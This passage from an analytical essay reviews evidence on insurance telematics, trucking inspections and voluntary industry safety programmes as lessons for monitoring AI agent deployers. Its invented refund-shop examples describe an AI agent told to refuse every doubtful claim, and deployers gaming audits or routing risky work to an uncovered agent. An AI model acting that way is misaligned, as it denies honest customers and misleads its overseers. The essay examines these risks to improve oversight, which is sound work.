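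Like safer drivers, older and better-educated ones and those with newer cars minded tracking less. The link between safety and dislike of tracking seems to matter more for selection than the discounts do. In the full model, joiners would have been 21% safer than other drivers even without tracking. A simpler version gives only 6.7%. It leaves out the link between a driver's hidden risk and their dislike of tracking, and also leaves out differences in how much people like this particular insurer. (The size of the selection effect is uncertain in any case. Jin and Vasserman get 17% from a rough calculation on the claims data, and the 39 and 44 claims in the table above differ by 11%.)

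It is unclear why safer drivers object less to being tracked. Perhaps careful drivers barely have to change how they drive, while fast drivers have to slow down or hear the device beep.

### Why refusing stayed cheap

Tracking did not set off a chain of departures from the untracked pool, because too few safe drivers left to raise its price much. Suppose 15% of customers accept tracking and are 21% safer than the rest. When they leave, the pool's average risk rises by only about 3%. The typical driver in the study paid about $760 a year for liability cover, so a matching price rise would add about $25. Few people would accept tracking to save $25 if they would pay $93 to avoid it.

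The insurer left its prices for untracked drivers unchanged, partly because some state regulators dislike price increases of any kind. Jin and Vasserman simulated what the insurer would do if it were free to maximise its profit. It would add a surcharge of only 2.7% for drivers who refused tracking, because customers facing a larger one would move to a competitor. It would also raise the sign-up discount from 4.6% to 22.1%. The share of all drivers in the market, including other insurers' customers, who had a tracking device would grow from 3.0% to 4.4%.

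So even a generous reward might leave most of the market untracked. But the simulation keeps competitors' prices fixed, and the authors warn against using their estimates to predict the effects of far more people joining. The estimates do not show that unravelling is impossible in car insurance. A cheaper or less intrusive device could lower the $93, and if more drivers joined, those who stayed out would be a visibly riskier group.

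### If competitors could see the scores

Because the insurer kept drivers' scores to itself, it could offer a safe driver a price that no competitor would match and still earn more than usual on that customer. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme made drivers better off by $11.60 a year on average, including those who refused, and raised the insurer's profit by $7.90 per driver. Competitors lost $6.20, leaving a net gain of $13.30. Without the safer driving, the net gain would have been $4.80, so most of the benefit came from changing how people drove rather than from sorting them by risk.

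They then simulated a rule that would force the insurer to share its scores. Competitors could use the scores to poach the safest drivers at renewal, without paying for any devices or sign-up discounts. The insurer would then have less reason to recruit volunteers and would spend less on recruiting them.

| Simulated outcome | Actual pricing | Most profitable pricing | Scores shared with competitors |
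|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of market tracked | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Gain to drivers, per driver per year | baseline | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |
| Total gain, per driver per year | baseline | +$8.40 | +$2.90 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing scores would reduce monitoring and leave drivers worse off, based on a comparison with the most profitable pricing, which the insurer was not using. Compared with the insurer's actual pricing, the simulated market with shared scores has slightly more tracking and slightly better-off drivers. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary by the research organisation that circulated the paper, also compares the sharing rule with the higher-gain scenario, in which the programme is worth about $21 per driver instead of $13.

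The simulation assumes that competitors use the shared scores but never start tracking drivers themselves. Jin and Vasserman think a better rule might work like a patent, letting the insurer keep its data private for a short time before others could use it. The same conflict could arise with AI agents, because an insurer that pays to collect logs wants to profit from them, while other insurers and deployers would learn more if it shared them.

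Competition seems to erode the advantage even without such a rule. *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (Reimers and Shiller, 2019) compared US states and insurers that introduced tracking at different times. Early adopters earned higher profits at first, but lost that gain as other insurers followed. However, Jin and Vasserman note that the public filings used to date these introductions put the start of the programme they studied up to four years too early in some states, largely because the insurer ran trials before the full launch.

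### Other tests of selection in car insurance

Most research on selection in car insurance is about whether riskier drivers buy more cover, not which drivers agree to be tracked. Researchers usually test for a correlation between how much cover people have and how many accidents they later have. That correlation reflects both selection and moral hazard, whose effects can cancel each other out.

Robinson, Sloan and Eldred (2018), in *Advantageous Selection, Moral Hazard, and Insurer Sorting on Risk*, surveyed people in four US states who both drove and drank alcohol, asking about their habits, their attitudes to risk and their own estimates of what might go wrong. About a year later they asked the same people what had happened since. Safer drivers tended to buy more cover, but having more cover made people less careful. These two effects cancelled out, so cover and accidents were uncorrelated.

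Insurers caused some of that selection themselves. Drivers who looked safer on the traits that insurers check tended to end up with better-rated companies. Similarly, if the members of a voluntary AI scheme are mostly careful deployers, that might reflect whom the scheme admits as well as who applies.

Results from other countries are mixed. Robinson and colleagues list positive correlations in French and Israeli data and none in several North American studies. In Germany, Spindler, Winter and Hagmayer (2014), in *Asymmetric Information in the Market for Automobile Insurance*, found that the result depended on the level of cover and the type of risk. Forsstedt, in *Asymmetric Information on Risky Behaviour*, found a positive correlation in Sweden. Yet Swedish drivers with risky habits that their insurer did not know about were less likely to buy full cover, so the correlation alone would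 have been misleading about which drivers chose it.

Recorded driving behaviour should be better evidence than accident counts of whether riskier drivers buy more cover, since accidents are rare. Geyer, Kremslehner and Muermann (2020), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, combined distance, number of trips and speeding into a single measure, which predicted accident risk but had no significant link to how much cover drivers bought. In an earlier version of the research, Kremslehner and Muermann reported that people who sped more bought less liability cover, while those who drove more at night bought more cover for their own car. The change between versions suggests that the result depends heavily on how driving is measured.

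These studies don't contradict Jin and Vasserman, because choosing cover is a separate decision from accepting a tracking device. But they give no general reason to expect drivers who volunteer for tracking to be safer. The evidence that safer drivers choose tracking comes mainly from one insurer's programme.

### How many drivers accept tracking now

Tracking has become more common in the US since that programme, though estimates vary by source. J.D. Power (2022), a market research company, put participation at 16% of car insurance customers, double the 2016 level. The Maryland Insurance Administration, the state regulator, gives lower figures in its *Telematics Survey Report* (2025). The report draws on 16 insurers' own records and shows a rise from 9.5% of policies in 2021 to 13.2% in 2023. The highest estimate, 26%, comes from an online survey of 2,000 people in April 2026, described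 in LendingTree's *66% of Drivers Would Share Driving Data to Lower Insurance Rates*. The sample was not random, and people who answer online surveys may be more willing than most to share data.

Some drivers are not tracked because no insurer has offered them a tracking programme. In the LendingTree survey, 24% said they had never received an offer but would consider one. Insurance Journal's *Customers’ Search for Better Auto Rates Has UBI Heating Up* (2026) cites J.D. Power's finding that only 17% of insurers offered such programmes to shoppers. About 60% of people who get an offer say they accept, according to the TransUnion surveys quoted in Carrier Management's *What if your car insurance reflected how you actually drive* (2026). Only 10% to 20% finished the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, but the TransUnion figure is self-reported and counts everyone who signed up, including any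 who later quit.

In Arity's survey, 89% of drivers said they would share their data for savings, several times the share who actually do. A survey asking companies whether they would join an AI monitoring scheme would probably overstate participation to a similar degree.

Drivers have some reason to hesitate. In Maryland, tracking lowered the price at renewal for 31% of enrolled policies in 2023 and raised it for 24%. The price did not change for the other 45%, partly because some had not yet reached a renewal. In the LendingTree survey, 58% of drivers expected that enrolling would reduce their costs. Their most common worry was that their price would go up or their discount would shrink.

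State law also affects which drivers have a choice. Maryland generally forbids insurers from requiring tracking as a condition of coverage. In California, the state's Insurance Department and consumer and privacy groups have opposed a bill to permit discounts for monitored driving, according to CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance* (2026).

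Uptake has fallen in Italy, where a "black box" in the car lowers the premium. Business24's *assicurazioni rc auto media a 353 euro* (2022) reported that 21.2% of motor liability policies included one. By the last quarter of 2024 the share was 17.8%, according to IVASS (2025), the Italian insurance regulator.

Young drivers are the most likely to sign up. In the UK, Life Insurance International reports that 14.4% of people aged 18 to 24 have a usage-based or pay-as-you-go policy, compared with 2.8% of older people. LendingTree found that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were enrolled in a tracking program, compared with 15% of those aged 62 to 80. Young people pay high premiums because as a group they crash often, so they have the most to gain from showing that they drive safely.

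A raw comparison could show that tracked drivers have more accidents than untracked ones, even if the safest drivers of every age are the ones who join. Jin and Vasserman avoid this by comparing drivers of similar age and record. Studies of AI monitoring schemes may need a similar adjustment, because a start-up with no track record has more to gain from proving itself than an established company does. If start-ups have more incidents on average, a scheme could appear to attract careless companies even if it attracted the most careful start-ups.

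## Does being monitored change behaviour, and does the change last?

A large randomised trial confirms that drivers speed less and brake more gently when an app scores them and a reward depends on the score. Whether they keep this up after the monitoring ends is less certain. When the US made electronic monitoring compulsory for truckers, small carriers broke the monitored rule less often, but inspectors caught their drivers speeding and driving unsafely more often.

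An insurer monitoring an AI agent might not be able to tell whether a fall in errors reflects a lasting improvement, temporary good conduct, or a shift in risk. Suppose the refund shop accepts monitoring and its wrongful payouts fall from 7 to 5 per million tasks. The shop may have written a payment cap into the software, which will remain after the monitoring ends. It may have told a manager to check refunds carefully only until the insurer had set next year's premium. Or it may have told the agent to refuse every doubtful claim, which would reduce payments to fraudsters but also deny refunds to more honest customers, a harm the insurer does not measure.

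### A trial that recorded everyone

*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run at the University of Pennsylvania for the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity funded by motoring clubs. The researchers recruited US drivers through Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that measured speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. For the first six weeks, the app only recorded their driving. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for 12 weeks.

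The app kept recording drivers in the control group, but they got no feedback and no reward for driving well. Drivers in the other three groups received weekly texts about their driving and could earn up to $100 at the end, based on their overall score. The first group got scores and tips on all four behaviours, much as a car insurer's customers do. The researchers told each driver in the second group to work on their lowest-scoring behaviour, while drivers in the third chose a behaviour themselves. The texts stopped after the 12 weeks, and the app recorded everyone for six more weeks.

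| | Control, 12 weeks | Feedback groups, 12 weeks | Control, next 6 weeks | Feedback groups, next 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour of driving | 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.7 to 8.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 8.6 to 9.7 | 11.8 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Phone in hand, minutes per hour of driving | 3.6 | 3.6 to 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

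During the 12 weeks, the feedback groups sped 11% to 13% less than the control group, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. Phone use did not change. Concentrating on one behaviour at a time made no clear difference.

A study without a control group would have missed much of this effect. Drivers who got feedback on all four behaviours averaged 8.5 hard brakes per 100 miles before the texts began and 7.8 afterwards, a fall of only 8%. Over the same period, the control group's average rose from 8.8 to 9.7. The later figures are adjusted for small differences between the groups, so the comparison with the earlier ones is rough. Something made drivers in both groups brake hard more often that spring and summer, and feedback more than offset it.

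Because the app recorded the control group too, the trial measures what feedback and rewards add to being recorded. If drivers were more careful because they knew the app was running, that would affect all four groups, and comparing them would not show it. About half of the control drivers said in a survey that the programme had helped them drive more safely, although it had given them no feedback. Some may have taken more care because of the app, and others may have given that answer out of politeness to the people paying them. A shop that sends its logs to an insurer and never hears back is in roughly the same position as these drivers.

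Drivers in the feedback groups earned on average only $2.67 more than control drivers would have earned for their own scores. Yet two thirds of them rated the chance to earn money as very or extremely helpful, a larger share than for the texts or the tips. So a reward might not need to pay much for each bit of improvement, as long as people notice it. The trial can't confirm this, because no group got feedback without the money.

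The trial did not find fewer crashes. In the survey, 5.2% of control drivers reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks, compared with 4.8% to 5.9% in the feedback groups. But only 72 drivers reported one, so the trial could easily have missed even a 30% fall. In Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), Ebert estimates that enrolling every driver in such a programme could prevent 300,000 US crashes a year, or about 5% of the total. That is far below the 30% reduction that Jin and Vasserman estimated for drivers who chose to be tracked. Both estimates are uncertain, and Ebert's extrapolates from people who answered an advertisement that offered $150 and included the words "Be safer". Random assignment made the four groups comparable with each other, but not with people who would never install the app.

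### An A for phone use

The drivers held their phones for about 6% of their driving time. Feedback did not reduce this as Ebert and colleagues had expected, and they blame the scoring. The app scored each behaviour out of 100 but did not adjust the scores to make them comparable. Holding a phone for 6% of the time earned an average score of 93, while speeding for 4% of the time earned 71, so a driver who saw both scores would reasonably have worked on speeding.

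Only 4% of the drivers told to start with their lowest score had to start with phone use. Across the three feedback groups, about a quarter of drivers said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week. Ebert told Penn Medicine that the average driver in effect got an "A" for phone use and should have got a "C".

The explanation is plausible, because earlier trials that focused on phone use, run by many of the same researchers, did reduce it. But this trial did not compare two ways of scoring, and people may simply find it harder to leave a phone alone than to brake gently.

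The same thing could happen with an AI agent. Say an insurer's dashboard gives a shop's refund agent 70 out of 100 for checking receipts and 97 for privacy, because 97% of its messages contain no personal data. The shop will probably work on receipt checking, even if the other 3% of messages include customers' bank details.

### Risky drivers changing the most

Lee, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, studied the effect of tracking itself in a year-long randomised experiment that an insurer ran with a major Asian car rental firm. Drivers drove less harshly while a telematics device monitored them, and those who were riskier to begin with changed more.

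This is good for safety but makes it harder for the insurer to tell drivers apart. In an invented example, one driver brakes harshly 12 times a month when unmonitored and another does so 6 times. With the device on, the first cuts back by 7 and the second by 1, so the insurer sees 5 harsh brakes from each. If the insurer knows that monitoring removes 4 on average and adds 4 back to both, it estimates 9 for each, which is too low for the risky driver and too high for the safe one.

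Lee and colleagues found that a firm that allows for the monitoring effect but ignores how that effect varies with risk could more than double the share of drivers it misclassifies. It could do worse than a firm that ignores the tracking data and uses ordinary customer profiles. They suggest first running a pilot to estimate how the response to monitoring varies with risk, then using that estimate to correct the scores.

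Jin and Vasserman suspected that drivers who refuse tracking are less able to change how they drive, but in the rental experiment the riskier drivers changed more. If people who refuse are mostly risky drivers, compulsory tracking might improve their driving more than it improves volunteers' driving. However, renters differ from people insuring their own cars, and a driver may refuse for reasons unrelated to risk.

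If AI deployers followed this pattern, a careless deployer's logs would look much like a careful one's for as long as the insurer was reading them. An insurer that monitored for three months and then fixed the premium for a year would be basing that premium only on how the deployer behaved while monitored.

### When the feedback stops

In the Pennsylvania trial, the feedback groups still had better overall safety scores than the control group in the six weeks after the texts and rewards ended. Some differences for single behaviours were no longer statistically significant, mostly because the estimates became less precise. For example, drivers who had received feedback on all four behaviours still braked hard 18% less often than the control group, about the same reduction as before, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

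Ebert and colleagues conclude that their results lessen the concern that insurers reward risky drivers who drive safely only while monitored. That goes too far, because during the follow-up the app was still recording, the drivers knew it, and the researchers were paying them $5 a week to keep it running. The follow-up shows that drivers keep their new habits for at least six weeks without feedback or rewards, but it can't show how they drive after the app is removed.

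In other experiments, the change was less lasting. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?*, a study of insurance apps, describes an experiment with young drivers who got discounts for keeping to the speed limit. They sped somewhat less, but their speeding increased again when the discounts ended.

In the rental experiment, most drivers kept part of their improvement after the device was switched off, but some drove more riskily than before. Lee and colleagues attribute the lasting improvement to habit and the riskier driving to crowding out, the economists' term for outside pressure weakening someone's own reasons for behaving well. For example, a driver who used to be careful out of conscience may come to see careful driving as something the insurer pays for.

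Habit and crowding out would also change Jin and Vasserman's split, in which monitoring explained 0.009 of the 0.014 gap in claims. The 0.009 is the rise in claims after tracking ended. If drivers kept a third of their improvement, that rise was only two thirds of the true monitoring effect, which would be 0.0135. Monitoring would then explain almost the entire gap, and drivers who volunteered would have been barely safer than the rest to begin with. If tracking instead left drivers filing 0.002 more claims than they would have without it, the monitoring effect would be 0.007, and selection would account for half the gap. Jin and Vasserman found no clear sign of such habits, so their split remains the best guess, but moderate changes in later behaviour would overturn it.

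### Improvement without a control group

Drivers also improve in insurers' own data, but without randomised controls it is hard to say how much of the improvement monitoring caused. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, used records from a major US insurer that emailed drivers weekly reports and gave them a device that warned them immediately when they braked hard. According to the published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), customers who opted in braked hard 21% less often after six months. They did not drive fewer miles, perhaps because braking habits are easier to change than the distance people need to drive.

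The researchers had no record of how participants drove before joining, or of how other customers drove, because the device came with the programme. If participants became more careful on the day they plugged it in, the 21% does not include that improvement. Some of the improvement may also have come from people leaving. About 15% of participants dropped out in weeks 11 and 12, and *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* links a marked decline in harsh braking to their departure. Soleymanian and colleagues did find that drivers improved more in US states with a type of insurance law that tends to make premiums higher. Since drivers everywhere got the same feedback, this suggests that money also affected how they drove.

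*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2025) followed 498 new customers of a European insurer for 35 weeks. Their app scored each trip but offered no reward, and most customers soon stopped looking at it. Of the 212 with enough data to show a trend, only 30 passed the statistical test for improvement. Even that may overstate the effect, because the test was loose enough that about 21 would have passed if nobody's driving had changed.

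Drivers with the worst scores in their first week seemed to improve most, similar to the finding from the rental experiment. Because the researchers ranked drivers by that week alone, the pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean. Someone who has an unusually bad first week will tend to score better later without changing anything. An AI scheme whose members often join just after an embarrassing failure would have the same problem, because their incident rates would probably fall even if the scheme did nothing.

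### After the inspector leaves

Much of the monitoring available to AI deployers is occasional, such as a yearly audit. US trucking has long records of what happens between inspections. Officers at highway weigh stations closely check some trucks, along with their drivers and the drivers' logs. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) matched the inspection records of more than 23 million trucks from 1996 to 2018 with police crash reports, and compared each truck's accident rate just before and just after an inspection.

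Truck accident rates were flat over the two weeks before an inspection and jumped by 44.6% right after it. The increase lasted for at least two weeks, and smaller increases were detectable for up to a year. Liang attributes this to drivers knowing that another inspection is unlikely. A truck that passes a thorough check can get a sticker that exempts it from reinspection for three months, and inspectors generally concentrate on trucks that haven't been checked recently. Accidents involving reckless driving and poor maintenance rose after inspections, as did accidents involving only the truck, which are usually the trucker's fault.

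A truck that crashed badly last week is unlikely to turn up at a weigh station today, which could make the days before an inspection look safer than they were. Liang checked for this by leaving out trucks that had serious accidents and needed repairs, and the result held. She estimates that the current design causes 1,803 extra accidents a year. Abolishing inspections would not necessarily prevent them, because drivers may have been careful beforehand only because an inspection was due.

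In states where inspections were less predictable, accidents rose less afterwards or fell. An AI deployer that passes an audit in January and knows the auditor will not return until the next January is in the same position as a trucker who has just received a new inspection sticker.

The US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), runs four intensive inspection campaigns a year and announces three of them in advance. Gordon (2022), in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week’s Inspection Blitz*, describes a study by Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott, who found that 14% to 16% of single-truck carriers stay off the road during announced campaigns. The trucks inspected are newer than usual, which suggests that owners of old trucks are staying home. A report based only on these inspections would therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

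Even so, Balthrop and Scott favour announcing the dates. Large carriers can't park thousands of trucks for three days, so they repair them instead. Announced equipment campaigns reduced maintenance violations by 1.8% over about two months, while announced driver checks reduced driver violations by 1.2% for only two weeks. Unannounced campaigns had no such effect, though *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say* in Truck News reports that they didn't lead carriers to avoid inspection either.

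These gains are small and are in violations rather than accidents, so Liang's results are the better guide to harm. But the two findings are compatible, because a company can fix things when it has advance notice of an inspection and relax when it knows that nobody will be back soon. The difference between two months and two weeks also makes sense, because a new brake pad keeps working after the inspector leaves, while a driver has to decide every day whether to rest. By analogy, monitoring should affect an AI deployer for longer when it leads to a payment cap or a software test than when it leads a manager to read refunds more carefully.

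### Electronic logs and faster trucks

From December 18, 2017, the US required nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records how long the driver has been working. Federal rules limit those hours to prevent fatigue, and drivers could falsify the paper logs that the devices replaced. The government expected the change to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used such carriers as a comparison group. It also used the difference-in-differences method, treating the extra change among small carriers as the effect of the mandate. This measures the effect on companies that had not volunteered, which studies of drivers who opt in to tracking cannot do.

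Small carriers did follow the working-hours rules better after the mandate. In MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers report that 10.6% of inspections of one-truck businesses found a deliberate violation, such as a false log, before the mandate. That fell to 8.0% in the first months and 6.0% once officials began enforcing it strictly in April 2018. The University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, puts the fall at 43% in its summary of the published paper. Small carriers still broke the rules more often than large ones. Both groups now had the devices, so monitoring can't explain the remaining gap. It may reflect other differences between early adopters and the rest, including size.

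Meanwhile, drivers for small carriers committed more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Unadjusted weekly counts rose from 248 to 356 for one-truck businesses, or about 43%, compared with 18.6% for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5% for large carriers. Adjusting for the rise at large carriers would leave an increase of about 35% for one-truck businesses. The published paper's estimate is 26%.

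Crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. One-truck businesses had 11.6% more crashes per week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, although that figure does not account for growth in the number of trucks or the amount of freight. When the researchers accounted for both, they still found no improvement.

The researchers' explanation is that truckers are usually paid by the mile, so a driver who can no longer work an extra hour off the books can make up the distance by driving faster. They call this offence displacement, a criminology term for a shift from an offence that has become easier to detect to one that has not. Here the new offence could be more dangerous than the old one, because research links fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

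The evidence for displacement is good but not conclusive. The comparison group contains only eight carriers (seven, according to Lockridge's 2022 *ELD Mandate*), all of them huge, and the data end five months after strict enforcement began. The lack of a fall in crashes is weaker evidence than the rise in unsafe driving, because the government had predicted only a modest benefit and crash counts vary a lot for other reasons. Some critics wanted the researchers to count only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that these are difficult to identify, and that recorded violations are a less noisy measure of how people drive.

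A critic in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepts the findings on crashes but says speeding violations have fallen. He credits telematics systems, which carriers often buy along with the logging device and which report a truck's speed to the office. Both accounts could be right, because a driver whose manager can see the truck's speed has a reason to slow down, while someone who owns a single truck has no manager. If so, whether monitoring shifts unsafe driving into speeding depends on what else the company measures.

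Later evidence has not settled whether the electronic logging mandate made roads safer. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government can't confirm that it did. Two federal agencies had proposed tackling speeding directly, with devices that limit how fast heavy vehicles can go. According to FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), they have withdrawn the proposal on the grounds that trucks moving slower than the traffic around them are a hazard. FMCSA also kept an exemption from electronic logs for trucks built before 2000, so carriers can legally avoid the logs by running old trucks.

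A refund shop has similar options. If the insurer counts only wrongful payments, the shop can reduce them by making the agent refuse more claims. If wrongful payments fell from 7 to 5 per million tasks while wrongful refusals rose from 20 to 26 (invented figures again), the insurer would record a 29% improvement, although the agent's total mistakes would rise from 27 to 31. The shop could also move its riskiest refunds to a second agent that the contract doesn't cover, much as a carrier could keep an old truck.

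### Contesting the record

Monitored companies can also improve their record without changing how they operate. In the US, trucking companies can ask the regulator to leave certain crashes out of their safety score if they can show that the driver could not have prevented them. Lockridge describes another study by Scott and Balthrop, who found that carriers with one truck had contested 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1%. Carriers with more than 5,000 trucks had contested 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%, and they also won more often.

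Large companies have staff to file the paperwork to dispute a crash, while an owner who drives all day does not. Counting only at-fault crashes made large firms look 25% safer relative to independent drivers, but predicted future accidents no better than counting every crash did. An AI scheme that lets members dispute incidents would probably favour deployers with compliance departments in the same way. If those deployers were also the most likely to join, members' records would look better than non-members' partly because members had more incidents removed.

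## Do companies that join voluntary safety programmes perform better?

Companies that join voluntary safety programmes usually don't perform better. Companies in the US chemical industry's best-known programme polluted more than comparable companies when it began, and they cleaned up no faster afterwards. Plants that paid for certification to an international environmental standard were cleaner to begin with and then improved further. Differences in who checked members' conduct explain only part of this contrast, because the chemical programme later required outside certification and researchers could detect no effect.

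Most of this evidence is about pollution. Since 1987, US law has required factories to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have joined a voluntary scheme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members on the same measure. Nobody can yet do this for companies whose AI agents make wrongful refunds.

### What a company gets out of joining

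Drivers who accept a tracking device mostly want cheaper insurance, but a company's managers may have several other reasons to join a voluntary safety programme. Some of those reasons appeal most to companies with something to hide.

One reason to join is that a company shares a reputation with its competitors. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one US chemical company also hurt others. This damage to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its own programme, Responsible Care. So membership benefited chemical companies whether or not it made their plants safer.

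Shared blame also affects which industries have programmes. Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that the codes arose in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy.

Companies may also hope for gentler treatment from regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections than other chemical companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Innes and Sam (2008) found that participants in a voluntary programme run by EPA got some relief from normal enforcement, even though EPA had promised they would get none.

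Membership can also help in court, because a company that follows its industry's usual practices can argue after an accident that it was not negligent. This defence is most useful to companies that expect accidents. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compares it to insurance and calls the programme a potential "smoke screen", because companies that once responded to criticism in different ways now all look alike. An unchecked monitoring badge that careless AI deployers get for cover creates the same problem.

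### The dirtier chemical companies

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to work on reducing waste, for example, but could choose their own targets, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the 1990s.

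King and Lenox (2000) followed about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but because they were large, they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, then compared the plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other companies. They also tended to work in more polluting parts of the industry and to pollute more than their direct competitors. But the correlation between membership and a company's pollution relative to its competitors was only 0.08, so an outsider could have inferred very little from membership alone about how well a company ran its plants.

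Most of the 1990 members had not exactly chosen Responsible Care, because they belonged to a trade association that lobbied for them and then adopted the code. They might have been dirtier than non-members only because dirty companies need lobbyists. But King and Lenox looked separately at companies that joined from 1991 onwards, when the code was well known, and found that these were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, though by less. There was no sign that clean companies left to protect their reputations.

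After joining, members reduced their pollution relative to competitors more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox are cautious about this result because it lost statistical significance when they compared each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison relied on little data. They are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed it.

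King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by turning critics' attention towards companies outside the programme. If so, comparing the two groups would make the programme look harmful even though it had reduced pollution overall. Non-members may instead have sped up for some unrelated reason.

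Members might have appeared to pollute more because they counted their releases more carefully, just as a deployer that looks for refund errors will report more of them. Later research makes this explanation of their slow progress less likely. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so members' plants were roughly four years behind.

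### Fewer accidents, possibly

The same two economists got a different answer for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, which makes the programme look ineffective or even harmful.

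But members ran more dangerous plants. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched them with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members would then have had 2.25 accidents without the programme. Splitting the gap in the same way as for the refund shops gives:

1.12 − 1.59 = (1.12 − 2.25) + (2.25 − 1.59)

−0.47 = −1.13 + 0.66

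This is a real example of the hypothetical case in which risky shops join and improve. The programme helps its members, but they still have a worse record than non-members because the negative selection effect is larger than the monitoring effect.

Their main estimate is much larger, at 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants, a 69% cut. To get it, they needed a factor that made companies more likely to join but had no direct effect on accidents, and they used the share of a company's toxic releases that came from hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share already had to cut these pollutants by law, so the programme's pollution code cost them little extra. The method fails if the equipment these companies installed to cut pollution also made their plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it didn't, because pollution controls and worker protection are separate matters under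 separate agencies.

The smaller estimate is easier to believe. According to the researchers' presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger one implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants, and it is significant only at the 10% level. However, matching can only account for differences that appear in the data.

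Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the same programme may reduce accidents but not pollution because of who bears the cost. A company pays for its own accidents through lawsuits and insurance, and it can prevent some of them cheaply once senior managers focus on them. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds is in a similar position, because the shop loses money when the agent pays a fraudster, while the customer bears the loss when the agent refuses an honest claim. A voluntary scheme with no outside checks would probably do more to prevent fraudulent refunds than wrongful refusals.

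### Half the releases by 1995

EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, was simpler. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. EPA wrote to chief executives to ask them to take part. A company could join without accepting any particular target and leave without penalty, according to Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011). Companies that joined got a certificate, a mention in EPA's reports and a chance to learn from other companies.

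About 1,300 of the roughly 8,100 companies that EPA invited joined the 33/50 programme. They made up only 16% of the companies but produced more than 60% of the releases. A scheme for AI deployers whose members caused the same share of harm could prevent far more of it than one whose members caused 8%. The 33/50 programme reached these companies partly because EPA approached the 600 largest polluters first, and more of them signed up than in any later round.

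EPA reported that the programme hit its 50% reduction target in 1994, a year early. But that total includes any reductions made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed, and reductions by companies that never joined. Economists have since tried to work out what the programme itself achieved.

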